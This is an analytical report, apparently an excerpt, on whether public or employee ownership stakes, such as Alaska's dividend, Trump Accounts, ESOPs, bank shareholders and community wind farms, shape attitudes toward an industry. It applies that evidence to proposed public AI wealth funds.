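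People who defend a dividend may not protect the fund itself as well. A proposal to manage the fund like a university endowment, with steadier withdrawals, stalled for years, largely because the public suspected an attack on the dividend. In the year to June 2026, the legislature made no transfer to protect the principal against inflation. APFC estimated that this would have required $1.5 billion. Goldsmith had expected dividend recipients to prevent that kind of neglect. Skipping the transfer did not reduce anyone's 2026 payment, so few people had an immediate reason to object.

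Norway built a larger fund without paying individuals anything. The fund holds about $375,000 per Norwegian, three times as much as Alaska's fund holds per resident. Norway puts all its net oil and gas income into the fund and withdraws a limited amount for the national budget. It could save that much because it kept its income tax and value-added tax when the oil money arrived, whereas Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980.

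Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, contrasts Alaska's success with the failure of oil states such as Venezuela and Libya, and credits the design of Alaska's institutions. Norway shows that good design doesn't have to include a dividend. Goldsmith doubts that Norway's system would have worked in Alaska, where politicians face constant pressure to spend, and the two places differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether it would have. A country with high taxes and wide trust in government may not need dividend recipients to protect its savings. The United States today probably has more in common with Alaska than with Norway.

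### Do Alaskans defend the oil industry?

Hammond also hoped that dividends would lead Alaskans to support oil projects that paid their way and oppose those that needed subsidies. Marks believes this happened but does not measure it. Alaskans do tend to favour drilling. Mahdavi (2019), in *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, quotes a book on the state's politics that says "Alaskans know who butters their bread".

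The dividend is only one possible reason Alaskans support oil drilling. About a third of the state's jobs depend on oil, directly or indirectly, and oil revenue has allowed the state to do without taxes that other Americans pay.

Alaskans have not consistently protected oil companies from taxes. The legislature raised oil taxes in 2007, after a scandal in which legislators took bribes from an oil-services company. It cut them in 2013, and about 53% of voters chose to keep the cut in a 2014 referendum. In 2020, about 58% of voters rejected a tax increase on the largest oil fields. Oil companies spent heavily in both campaigns and warned that higher taxes would cost jobs.

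The results of those two votes fit the idea that voters were worried about jobs better than the idea that dividends made them loyal to the oil industry. Alaskans own a fund that invests worldwide, so a tax on local oil profits costs the fund very little, and the revenue could pay for schools and leave more money for dividends. Unless the tax reduced production a great deal, someone who cared only about her dividend should have supported it.

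Goldsmith reported in 2011 that researchers had hardly studied the dividend's political effects. Nearly everyone in Alaska receives the same amount, so there is no obvious comparison group. Later researchers have compared Alaska with other states, or years of large payments with years of small ones, to find out whether the dividend makes people more likely to vote. Those studies don't measure what people think of oil companies. A survey of newcomers shortly before and after they qualified for their first dividend would be a better way to test whether the dividend changes those opinions.

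### Does the dividend make people vote?

A dividend could affect policy by changing who votes, even if it changed nobody's opinions. Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared the change in Alaska's turnout after the first payments in October 1982 with the change in the rest of the country. That November, turnout rose by 8.3 percentage points more in Alaska than elsewhere. The average gain from 1982 to 2000 was 6.6 points.

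When Loeffler adjusted for population, income and other conditions, the long-term figure hardly changed, but the 1982 figure more than doubled to 18.2 points. Such a large change means the 1982 estimate is not very reliable. The data include only two elections before the dividend and only one state that received it, so anything else unusual about Alaska in 1982 could distort the result. That November, Alaskans also elected a new governor and voted on whether to pay for moving the state capital.

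Loeffler also used more than a million individual survey responses. In the fullest model, the estimated increase in turnout was 15.3 points for 1982 but only 0.7 points for the period to 2000, which is indistinguishable from zero. The claim that the dividend raised turnout for nearly two decades therefore depends on the state-level figures.

Newer evidence strengthens the case that payments encourage voting. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) estimates the dividend's effect from yearly changes in its size. In elections for governor, a 10% increase in the payment, or about $190, raised turnout by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among young and poor people, and survey data suggested that the money made them less apathetic. Loeffler also found larger effects among less educated people, but among older rather than younger voters.

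Mahdavi found the opposite effect in a preliminary draft about a different programme. From 1973, Alaska paid $100 a month to people aged 65 or over who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. Officials sorted applications into numbered bins and did not always process them in order of arrival, so some applicants got their first payment just before the November 1976 election and others just after it. Mahdavi treats this timing as close to random.

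Among 448 registered voters, those paid before the election were about 10 percentage points less likely to vote than those paid afterwards. In Fairbanks, 12 of the 20 people paid before the election voted, compared with 30 of the 35 paid afterwards. Mahdavi suggests that the money may have given people something else to do, such as taking a trip. Comparing only people paid closer to the election gave estimates of about 20 to 29 points, with a wide margin of error. Mahdavi had no record of whether these people had voted before.

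Mahdavi compares people who had just received money with people who were about to receive it, so the comparison can't show whether the programme changed turnout in either group. The $100 a month was also worth much more than the dividend, roughly $6,600 a year in 2015 prices, and went only to old people. The draft is therefore weak evidence against the finding that Alaska's dividend raises turnout.

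The yearly payment from Sanders's fund would be close to Alaska's in size. If it led more young and poor people to vote, they might vote to demand a larger share of AI profits or more protection for their jobs, so higher turnout would not necessarily make AI disruption easier to accept.

### How an AI fund would differ

A public AI fund would have some of the same features as Alaska's, but the plans tie people to the industry in different ways.

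| | Alaska's fund | Norway's fund | Sanders's AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the fund | Part of the state's oil royalties | The state's net oil and gas income | Half the stock of the largest AI companies |
| What it owns | Investments around the world | Investments outside Norway | The AI companies themselves |
| Payment to individuals | Equal and yearly, set by the legislature | None | About $1,030 a year |
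| If the industry shrinks | New deposits fall | New deposits fall | The fund loses value |

An AI fund with an equal, visible dividend would probably make people strongly loyal to the payment, as in Alaska. They could also come to regard it as their property. Goldsmith found that Alaskans agree they own the oil wealth but disagree about whether they own it individually or together. Those who think they own it individually see the dividend as their share of the income, while many who think they own it together see the dividend as a government handout. Americans could have the same argument about AI wealth, especially if Congress wanted to spend some of it.

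It is harder to predict from Alaska whether owning a stake in AI companies would make people loyal to the industry. Alaskans can support a higher oil tax without reducing the value of their fund by much. A tax on AI companies would cost people with a stake in Sanders's fund much more, and the loss for people with a stake in OpenAI's broader fund would be somewhere in between.

An AI fund could separate owners from the industry, as Alaska's fund does, by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a worldwide portfolio. People would be less exposed to a crash in AI shares but would also have less reason to defend AI companies, so the companies that donated the shares might find such a fund less attractive.

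Oil also created many of Alaska's jobs, so an oil field worker can see the industry as the source of both her salary and her dividend. Someone who had lost her job to AI could not see AI companies as the source of both.

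## Baby bonds and employee share ownership

Employees of AI companies already get both a salary and shares from the industry. Some have publicly backed regulation that could have cost them money, but they are too unusual a group to show how shares would affect anyone else. Children with government investment accounts, by contrast, have no job to lose and can't withdraw the money for years. Some officials expect these accounts to turn children into supporters of capitalism, but there is no direct evidence yet that they do, and many families have never claimed theirs.

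### Connecticut, Britain and the Trump Accounts

A baby bond is an account that a state opens and funds for a child to use as an adult. Connecticut's programme fits that description most closely, while Britain's Child Trust Fund and the US government's Trump Accounts also let relatives add money.

| | Connecticut baby bonds | Child Trust Fund | Trump Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has one | Children born since July 2023 whose birth Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer people, paid for | Nearly all British children born from September 2002 to January 2, 2011 | Nearly all American children under 18 |
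| State payment | $3,200 | At first £250, or £500 for poorer families | $1,000, only for citizens born from 2025 to 2028 |
| Investment | A pool that the state treasurer manages | Usually shares, with cash as an alternative | Funds that follow a broad index of US shares, plus donated shares |
| Use | Education, a home, a business or retirement, between 18 and 30 | Anything, from 18 | From 18, under the rules for retirement accounts |

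Connecticut automatically enrols about 15,000 newborns a year, so roughly 50,000 children had a baby bond by late 2026. The state expects each child's $3,200 to grow to between about $11,000 and $24,000, depending on when the owner claims it, but nobody can claim before 2041. Until then, each child has only a share of a pool run by the treasurer, much like a citizen's share of a public wealth fund that pays no dividend.

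The Child Trust Fund is old enough to show what happens when the children grow up. Parents received a voucher and chose an account. If they did nothing for a year, the tax authority opened one for them, as it did for more than a quarter of the 6.3 million children. In September 2024, four years after the first holders turned 18, the tax authority counted about 671,000 unclaimed accounts, worth £2,212 on average and belonging to roughly a quarter of everyone who had reached 18. The count doesn't separate people who had never heard of their account from those who knew about it and left the money alone, but the tax authority's repeated appeals to young people to look for lost accounts suggest that many were unaware.

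A new British government cut Child Trust Fund payments in 2010 and ended them for babies born after January 2, 2011. It met little resistance, although millions of families had accounts. Unlike Alaskans, who have fought over their dividend for decades, these families had not received any money they could spend.

Trump Accounts opened on July 4, 2026. Parents, other relatives and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year, including up to $2,500 from an employer, according to Evans Legal. Charities can also contribute. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $250 per child for up to 25 million children aged 10 and under who live outside the richest areas.

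Few parents signed up at first. The Treasury had processed about 5.6 million forms for 73.4 million eligible children before it began enrolling them automatically (Tronco, 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). Automatic enrolment raised the number of accounts to nearly 70 million, but a parent still has to claim the account and request the $1,000 separately. Only about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000 by early December, a quarter of those eligible for the money, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation described in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). In a September survey by the nonprofit Commonwealth, 55% of eligible parents knew about the accounts and 5% had opened one.

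Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion by December 1, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). The money was in about 27 million accounts, an average of roughly $330 each, leaving more than 40 million others empty.

By default, the first deposit goes into an S&P 500 fund, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Accounts New Opportunities for Families Charities and Employers*. The IRS notes that the law excludes any index that covers a single industry, so parents can't choose an AI fund instead. The S&P 500 fund still invests a good deal in AI companies. At late 2024 index weights, about $214 of a $1,000 deposit would be in Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and one class of Alphabet's shares. At late 2025 weights, and with Alphabet's other shares and the chipmaker Broadcom included, the figure is roughly $290. The fund's stake in OpenAI and Anthropic comes mainly through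 Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which own parts of them.

An account with the average $330 would therefore have about $70 to $95 in AI-related companies. If a safety rule reduced the value of those shares by 10%, the child would lose less than $10, which is too little to give any parent a serious financial reason to oppose AI regulation.

### SpaceX shares for children

Trump Accounts may soon hold shares in an AI developer. SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Musk have since promised two SpaceX shares to every active account. At the mid-October price of $146.03, two shares would be worth about $292, so a child with the government's $1,000 could have at least as much in SpaceX as in all the AI-related companies in the index fund.

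*Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that SpaceX will issue new shares for its half of the gift, which makes each existing share worth slightly less, and that Musk cannot give his half until June 2027. No other plan has come as close to giving ordinary Americans shares in an AI company, though the shares are only partly a stake in AI because much of SpaceX's business is in rockets and satellite internet.

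Families can't refuse donated shares. They generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first (Almazora, 2026, *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*). The Treasury acknowledged in its regulations that donors want this holding period because they hope families will feel "they have a stake in the fate of the corporation".

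That hope depends on loyalty, because the sums are too small for self-interest to matter much. A family with three children would lose about $88 if SpaceX shares fell by 10%. The evidence for loyalty is poor. The students with Starbucks shares felt no warmer towards the company, even though they had agreed to take part. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute complained to Almazora that parents can't choose the asset or sell it.

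The gift's age limit could create a natural experiment. Researchers could survey teenagers just young enough to receive the shares and others just too old, many of whom will be able to vote in 2028. They would have to compare everyone eligible with everyone ineligible, whether or not a parent had claimed the account, because parents who claim accounts are probably already more interested in investing.

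### What the Oklahoma trial measured

The best evidence on children's accounts comes from SEED for Oklahoma Kids, or SEED OK, a randomised trial led by Washington University in St. Louis. In 2007, the researchers drew newborns at random from the state's birth records and interviewed 2,704 of their caregivers, nearly all of them mothers. They assigned 1,358 children to receive $1,000 in a college savings account that the state owned. These children's families also got information about saving and an incentive to open their own account, and poorer families could have their savings matched. The other 1,346 children received nothing from the trial.

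Mothers whose children had accounts kept higher hopes for the children's education and reported slightly fewer symptoms of depression. Huang, Sherraden and colleagues reported in 2014 that the children also did somewhat better on a measure of social and emotional development at about age four, mainly in disadvantaged families. The measure relied on mothers' answers to a questionnaire, so part of the difference could come from mothers viewing the same behaviour more optimistically.

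These effects appeared more than a decade before anyone could spend the money on college, so a small account can evidently influence a family that has not yet used it, as long as the parents know about it. But the SEED OK researchers set out to study saving, education and child development, and their published results do not cover political views.

The children turned 18 in 2025, so the midterms of November 2026 were the first federal elections in which they could vote. Oklahoma's voter records show who voted and which party each voter registered with. Researchers could match these records to the two groups to test cheaply whether having an account from birth affects turnout or party registration. With 2,704 families, they could reliably detect a difference in turnout of about five percentage points. An effect on party registration as small as those in the share experiments would be harder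 to detect.

### Will the accounts make the young favour capitalism?

In July 2026, a Treasury official called Trump Accounts an "antidote" to socialism, arguing that they would teach young Americans about finance (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts can be 'antidote' to socialism*). The rightward shift in the English experiment gives this argument some support, but those investors made a decision every week, while a child with an index fund may never open the app. The British panel study, which found no link between growing assets and Conservative support, is a closer match to these accounts.

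Britain has already raised a generation with Child Trust Fund accounts, and how that generation votes gives the Treasury official little reason for optimism. The accounts went to children born from September 2002 onwards, who made up more than half of the 18-to-24-year-olds eligible to vote in the 2024 general election. About 8% of that age group voted Conservative, according to YouGov. This figure can't show whether the accounts affected votes, because the Conservatives did badly almost everywhere that year and young people leaned left long before the accounts existed. But if the accounts had a large effect, other influences on young people's politics outweighed it.

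A fair test would compare people born just before and just after September 1, 2002. The older group would have had no account, while the younger group would have had £250 or £500 invested from birth, though only those who knew about the account could have learned from it. In England that date also separates school years, so the two groups differ in more than their accounts. Scotland's school year has a different cut-off, so it would be better to compare people born there.

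Exaggerated promises could also turn account holders against markets. The government's calculator projects that $1,000 could grow to $243,000 by age 55, which assumes a return of more than 10% a year. At 7%, the account would hold about $41,000 at age 55 and only about $3,400 at age 18. A young adult looking for work in an economy that AI had disrupted might not see $3,400 as her share of AI's success.

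### Employee share ownership

An employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, gives workers a stake in their company through a trust. The company puts shares into the trust, or the trust borrows money to buy them and the company repays the loan. The trust then credits shares to each worker's account, usually in proportion to pay. Workers earn the right to keep their shares over several years of employment. They normally pay nothing and receive the value of the shares when they leave or retire. About 15 million Americans belong to such plans, according to the National Center for Employee Ownership.

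The lawyer Louis Kelso set up the first ESOP in 1956, worried that machines were doing more and more of the work of production. He and the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958) that workers would therefore need to own capital to make a living. OpenAI makes much the same case for a Public Wealth Fund.

Technology companies more often use stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the shares rise to $50, she gains $40 on each one. If they fall to $5, her option is worthless, but she hasn't lost any of her own money. Many companies now grant shares instead, handing them over in stages, often over four years.

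In 1994, pilots, mechanics and other staff at United Airlines accepted years of lower pay and benefits in return for 55% of the company. Flight attendants did not take part. Relations improved at first, but by the summer of 2000 pilots were refusing overtime in a dispute over pay, and thousands of flights were delayed or cancelled. The airline went bankrupt in 2002, which wiped out the employees' shares. These workers owned far more of their company than the public would own of any AI company under OpenAI's 5% proposal, yet they still put their pay first once they thought the airline could afford more. They had accepted the original cuts because they had bargained over the terms and expected to keep their jobs. Someone replaced by AI would have less bargaining power and less job security.

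Researchers have studied employee ownership's effects on work much more than its effects on politics. Kruse, Freeman and Blasi's *Shared Capitalism at Work* (2010) draws on a survey of more than 40,000 employees in 14 companies. Employees with a larger financial stake were more willing to confront colleagues who weren't working, and the benefits of sharing ownership and profit were greatest where staff had a say in decisions and little supervision. These findings are about the workplace, so they offer little evidence of how ownership affects views on regulation or taxes.

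### Does a say at work carry over into politics?

Carole Pateman argued in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) that people learn to be active citizens by taking part in decisions at work. Political scientists call this the spillover thesis. Applied to stakes in AI companies, it predicts that voting and attending meetings would change people more than receiving dividends would.

Edward Greenberg's *Workplace Democracy* (1986) compared workers in the plywood cooperatives of the Pacific Northwest with workers in conventional mills. The cooperatives' members owned the mills, elected the directors and shared the profits. They showed some signs of greater political activity, but they did not develop the more egalitarian outlook that many supporters of workplace democracy had expected. If anything, they thought more like small business owners. The cooperatives combined ownership with a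 say in decisions, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and people who buy into a cooperative may have had that outlook already.

Later evidence on participation itself is more favourable to Pateman. Budd, Lamare and Timming (2018), in *Learning about Democracy at Work*, found that European employees with more say in their jobs were also more active in politics. This correlation may not be causal, since confident people may speak up both at work and in politics. Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Paluck addressed this problem with a field experiment in a Chinese textile factory, described in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice* (2020).

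Wu and Paluck ran a six-week experiment with 1,752 workers in 65 groups. They randomly chose some groups to replace one supervisor-led meeting a week with a 20-minute discussion in which workers talked about problems and set their own goals. Afterwards, workers in the discussion groups were less deferential to authority, more critical of how fair society was and more willing to take part in decisions outside work. A smaller experiment with university staff in the United States also supported the thesis.

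The workers in the Chinese factory received no shares, but two hours of discussion, spread over six weeks, made them more questioning rather than more content. If citizens had a real say in how an AI fund voted its shares, they might become more politically active and more critical of AI companies. None of the leading proposals would give them that say. Sanders's bill leaves the voting to seven commissioners, and families with SpaceX shares can't decide whether to keep them.

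### Staff with large stakes in AI companies

OpenAI's employees received stock worth an average of about $1.5 million each in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. Senior researchers get far more, so the typical grant is probably smaller. At a 4% yearly payout, $1.5 million would replace a $60,000 salary, so AI employees are among the few workers whose shares could insure them against losing their jobs to AI. But a regulation that cut the company's value by 10% would cost someone with $1.5 million of stock $150,000, about ten thousand times as much as it would cost a citizen if a 5% public stake were divided equally among everyone.

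OpenAI used employees' equity to discourage criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and estimated that the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change the terms. The company released former employees from the promise.

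Those terms could have kept former employees quiet without changing their opinions, so their public statements may have made them seem to approve of the company more than they did. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who raised concerns about risk, including by withholding their equity. Citizens with a stake in a public fund could criticise AI companies without risking their money, so this effect of employee ownership should not carry over to them.

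Three months later, more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue them if they failed to. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

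The signatories show that a person can own a large stake in an AI company and still support regulating it, but not that the stake had no effect. Only a small fraction of these companies' many thousands of employees signed, and some former employees may have sold their stock. One more signature was also very unlikely to change Newsom's decision, so even if the bill would have hurt share prices, a signatory's expected financial loss was tiny, and annoying an employer was the greater risk.

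Current and former employees have continued to take public positions that their companies might have preferred them to avoid. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent, which investors wanted. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The signers were asking for limits on the government's use of AI, which is different from accepting limits on their own companies. But they were also siding with a competitor, so their financial interest in their own firms evidently didn't stop them.

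Donors with large stakes in AI have funded opposing sides of the debate over regulating it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both donors stand to gain a great deal if AI companies prosper, so the size of their stakes can't explain why they disagree. Their financial interests may still differ, because a rule that burdens a company's rivals more than the company itself can raise the value of its shares. Their beliefs about the dangers of AI also differ.

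Ordinary employees' donations are no better a guide to the effect of owning shares, because bosses influence them too. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang found in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2020) that employees of large American companies gave almost three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates.

Employees' views on AI affect who joins and who leaves AI companies. Many people joined Anthropic because they thought AI was dangerous, so their support for regulation came before their shares. People who lose confidence in a company's approach to safety often leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Those who stay will tend to be more comfortable with that approach, and because they own large stakes, it could look as though ownership had persuaded them.

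OpenAI's share sale in October 2025 offers a way around part of this problem. Employees could sell some of their stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, but only if they had held it for more than two years. If self-interest shapes views on regulation, an anonymous survey should find more support for costly safety rules among employees who had just passed the two-year mark and sold than among colleagues who had joined a few months too late to sell.

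## Owners and non-owners compared: bank regulation and wind farms

Americans who own shares are slightly less likely to support strict bank regulation than otherwise similar Americans who own none. People who live near a wind farm that their community owns, wholly or partly, tend to like it better than people who live near one owned by a company. Wind farms are a useful comparison for AI because their owners also live with the drawbacks. But neither the shares nor the turbines were assigned at random, so part of the difference in attitudes probably comes from earlier differences between owners and non-owners.

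### What controls and repeated interviews can do

People who trust banks are more likely to buy shares and to think that banks need few rules. Villages where residents like wind power are more likely to build their own turbines.

Researchers usually address selection by adding controls, comparing owners with non-owners of the same income, age, education and party. Controls can't remove the influence of a trait that nobody measured, such as trust in bankers. Controlling for party would also hide part of the effect of ownership if owning shares turned some people into conservatives, as it seems to have done in the Finnish phone conversions.

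Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as the British panel study of assets did, removes the influence of traits that never change. But only people who start or stop owning provide information about the effect of ownership, and other things may change at the same time. For example, a promotion could give someone her first shares and also lead her to dislike regulation.

### Share owners and the banks

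Congress approved a $700 billion bank bailout, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), in October 2008. In 2010 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules on lending, risky derivatives and failing banks. Pagliari, Phillips and Young (2020), in *The Financialization of Policy Preferences*, examined shareholders' views of both laws.

The main source was a survey of about 55,000 Americans in the autumn of 2010. Anyone who had money in a stock or a mutual fund, alone or with a spouse, counted as an owner. Nearly everyone answered the question on Dodd-Frank, but only about 7,500 answered the one on TARP. The table gives the difference between owners and non-owners in log-odds, where a minus sign means owners were less supportive.

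| What the comparison adjusts for | Dodd-Frank | TARP |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| Income, party, education, age and other traits | −0.10 | +0.22 |
| The same traits, after matching owners with similar non-owners | −0.13 | +0.28 |

In the matched comparison, a person with a 50% chance of supporting Dodd-Frank would have about a 47% chance if she owned shares. A person with a 25% chance of supporting the bailout would have a chance of just over 30% if she owned shares. Both differences are small. Being a Republican instead of a Democrat lowered support for Dodd-Frank about 26 times as much as owning shares did, on the same scale.

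The table also shows how much selection can distort a simple comparison. When Pagliari and colleagues adjusted for party and other traits as well as income, the gap on Dodd-Frank shrank by nearly three-quarters. On TARP, a clear gap appeared only after these adjustments. Party is a likely reason. Republicans disliked the bailout, and among households earning $40,000 to $50,000, 58% of Republicans owned shares, compared with 48% of Democrats. Adjusting for traits that weren't measured might change the results again.

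Pagliari and colleagues checked for one such trait, a general conservatism that their controls might have missed. They looked at four other issues that divided the parties: a climate bill, Elena Kagan's nomination to the Supreme Court, letting gay people serve openly in the military, and stem cell research. Owners were no more conservative than similar non-owners on any of them. General conservatism is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a specific faith in financial markets could still be one. A person with that faith might buy shares and oppose bank rules without having unusual views on stem cell research.

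The second dataset came from Catalist, a company that estimates how likely each American is to own various assets. Pagliari and colleagues matched its scores to about 33,000 survey respondents. Those with higher scores were again less supportive of Dodd-Frank and more supportive of the bailout, whether the asset was shares, mutual funds or retirement accounts. But the scores depend heavily on income, so the researchers could not adjust for it, and the result may just reflect what richer people think. People who own one kind of asset also tend to own the others, so it is hard to tell whether owning a passive fund affects people's views as much as owning shares they picked themselves.

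The third dataset followed some of the same people to 2014, by which time share prices had almost doubled. Owners were still somewhat less supportive of "more strictly regulating financial institutions", by 0.12 in log-odds, although the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Depending on the model, this gap was a third to a half as large as the gap between people who worked in finance and people who didn't. Overall, 78% of those surveyed wanted stricter regulation, so opposition was not the norm among shareholders.

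The panel interviewed the same people twice, but only 59 of them started or stopped owning shares between the interviews, far too few to show whether buying shares changed anyone's views. The gap between owners and non-owners persisted through a rising market, but the panel does not show what caused it. In the English experiment, which assigned shares at random, owners were also a little less supportive of regulating finance, so ownership may well explain some of the gap.

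### Why owners might have wanted stricter rules

Shareholders had good reason to support Dodd-Frank. The financial crisis had cut American share prices by more than half between late 2007 and early 2009, and rules that made another crash less likely would have protected their savings.

Suppose an investor had $100,000 in an index fund, with $15,000 of it in banks. A rule that took 10% off the banks' value would cost her $1,500. If the rule also made a crash that would halve her fund five percentage points less likely, it would save her $2,500 on average, so she should favour it. Only an investor who had most of her money in banks, or who doubted that the rule would make a crash less likely, would have a financial reason to oppose it.

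Self-interest more plausibly explains owners' support for the bailout. When the House of Representatives first rejected it, American share prices fell by about 7%, and Congress passed a revised version within days. Anyone with a retirement account could see how much the vote had cost them. Owners in the 2010 survey seem to have favoured government help for banks while being less supportive of government limits on them. A public that owned half of the AI companies might likewise be more willing to have taxpayers rescue them if they ran into trouble.

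A public AI fund would also give people a reason to want safety rules, since a serious accident could wreck the value of AI shares. The bank surveys suggest that owners may not think of regulation this way. Some scholars cited by Pagliari and colleagues argue that people who own financial assets come to see themselves as investors and grow more comfortable with risk. That would push them towards the industry's view, whatever they calculated their financial interest to be.

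The association between owning shares and opposing bank rules was strongest among the rich, defined as households with more than twice the median income (roughly $107,000 in 2014). Among households with less than two-thirds of the median (about $36,000), owning shares had no statistically significant association with views on either law. Poorer owners probably had much less invested, but the survey did not record how much anyone owned, so the researchers could not test that explanation. A universal AI stake would go mostly to people outside the richest group, for whom this evidence of an effect is weaker.

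By October 2010, the recession that followed the crisis had cost millions of Americans their jobs. AI may also put people out of work, so in that respect the banks were a closer match to it than most of the industries in the ownership experiments. Pagliari and colleagues adjusted for whether people were working, but they did not report separate results for owners who had lost a job, the group that would be the best guide to how a displaced worker with AI shares might feel.

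Pagliari and Young (2020), in *How Financialization is Reproduced Politically*, reviewed the wider evidence that the growth of finance creates political support for more of it, and called that evidence "still limited". They cite an analysis of 30 rich countries, which found that regulators in the most finance-heavy economies were the most active in tightening bank rules straight after the crisis. A country can evidently depend heavily on an industry and still regulate it after a serious failure.

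### Denmark's offer to the neighbours

Wind turbines can spoil a view, make noise and lower the price of nearby houses, while most of the electricity goes elsewhere. Denmark tried to win neighbours' support by letting them buy shares. From January 1, 2009, developers had to offer at least 20% of the shares in new turbines to local people, according to *Svar på KEF alm. del* (2024), an answer to parliament from the Danish climate and energy ministry. Permanent residents within 4.5 kilometres could buy at cost price, according to Knauf and le Maitre's *A matter of acceptability?* (2023), a review of 13 studies of local investment in wind farms.

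Denmark's parliament voted to repeal the rule about a decade later, passing Folketinget's *Lov om ændring af lov om fremme af vedvarende energi* (2020) on May 26, 2020. A political agreement published by Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet cites a review indicating that the offers had not created local support. People who live between four and eight turbine heights from a wind turbine (600 to 1,200 metres for a 150-metre turbine) now receive a yearly bonus of about 5,000 kroner (roughly $750) without having to invest. Developers may still offer shares, but Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet has rejected calls to bring the rule back.

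Johansen and Emborg, in *Wind farm acceptance for sale?* (2018), analysed answers from almost 2,000 Danes about wind farms planned close to the coast in 2015. Most of those who might invest already supported the projects, which is one reason the share offer failed. Buying shares also required spare money, and the offer's appeal varied with age and gender.

Danish shareholders would therefore have liked wind power more than their neighbours did even if owning shares had changed nobody's mind. If everyone received a free stake in AI companies, sceptics would become owners too, but Denmark's experience doesn't show whether that would change their views.

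*Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* (Leer Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen, 2020) covers three Danish wind projects, using interviews and focus groups. Knauf and le Maitre report that some residents in that study who bought shares said their investment did not mean they accepted the turbines, and one called the shares "self insurance" against the project. A worker might want AI shares for the same protection, but here it left the owner as opposed as before.

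### Villages that own their turbines

Results look much better where a whole community owns the turbines. The main comparisons come from Scotland and Germany.

| Places compared | Who owned the turbines | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigha and Kintyre, Scotland, 2006 | Gigha's islanders; developers in Kintyre | 68 residents and 38 tourists | Gigha was more positive about wind power |
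| Zschadraß and Nossen, Germany | A local foundation and a club owned 20% in Zschadraß; a company owned all of Nossen's | 100 residents in each place | 45% in Zschadraß and 16% in Nossen liked the idea of more wind power |
| Point and Sandwick, Dunvegan and Caithness, Scotland, 2021 | The community; a developer with a local co-operative; a developer | About 320 residents in total | Both places with local ownership were more accepting than Caithness |

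Attitudes to wind farms differed only in degree between Gigha, where the community owns the turbines, and Kintyre, where it does not. Warren and McFadyen (2010), in *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?*, found that most people in both places liked the look of the turbines. Gigha's residents call their three turbines the Dancing Ladies, which suggests an affection that few people feel for a financial holding such as a pension fund.

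The German gap was larger, at 29 percentage points, based on percentages in *Community Ownership Boosts Support for Renewables* (2011), an article by ILSR, which campaigns for local ownership. With 100 people in each place, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big. *Local acceptance of renewable energy* (Musall and Kuik, 2011) concludes that owning part of a wind farm can reconcile local people to it.

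But surveying 100 residents in each place still compares only one village that has a share with one that doesn't, so any other difference between the villages could explain the result. Zschadraß and Gigha had both organised themselves before they owned turbines. Zschadraß had started an ambitious energy plan after a devastating flood, and its residents had discussed the project in a local club. Gigha's islanders had taken on their turbines as part of an effort to reverse the island's decline.

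Zschadraß is still encouraging for supporters of a public AI fund. Its residents had no shares of their own to sell, but they benefited through lower kindergarten fees. If the comparison is fair, owning a stake collectively can make people view an industry more favorably, as long as the stake is local and they can see what it pays for.

*What makes local energy projects acceptable?* (Hogan, Warren and colleagues, 2022), the most recent of the three comparisons, found that residents' attitudes were about as favourable in Dunvegan, where a co-operative had a share in a developer's project, as in Point and Sandwick, where the community owned the whole wind farm. In Caithness, where a company owned the whole wind farm, 36% of residents supported it and 46% opposed it. However, most people in Point and Sandwick lived at least six miles from their turbines, while most people in the other two places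 lived closer. Distance may therefore explain some of the difference between Point and Sandwick and Caithness, but it can't explain why attitudes were more favourable in Dunvegan than in Caithness.

All 13 studies in Knauf and le Maitre's review surveyed people at a single point in time, so none followed a community before and after it owned a turbine. Knauf and le Maitre call the link between investment and acceptance conditional. It tended to appear where local politicians backed the project and residents had a long history of acting together.

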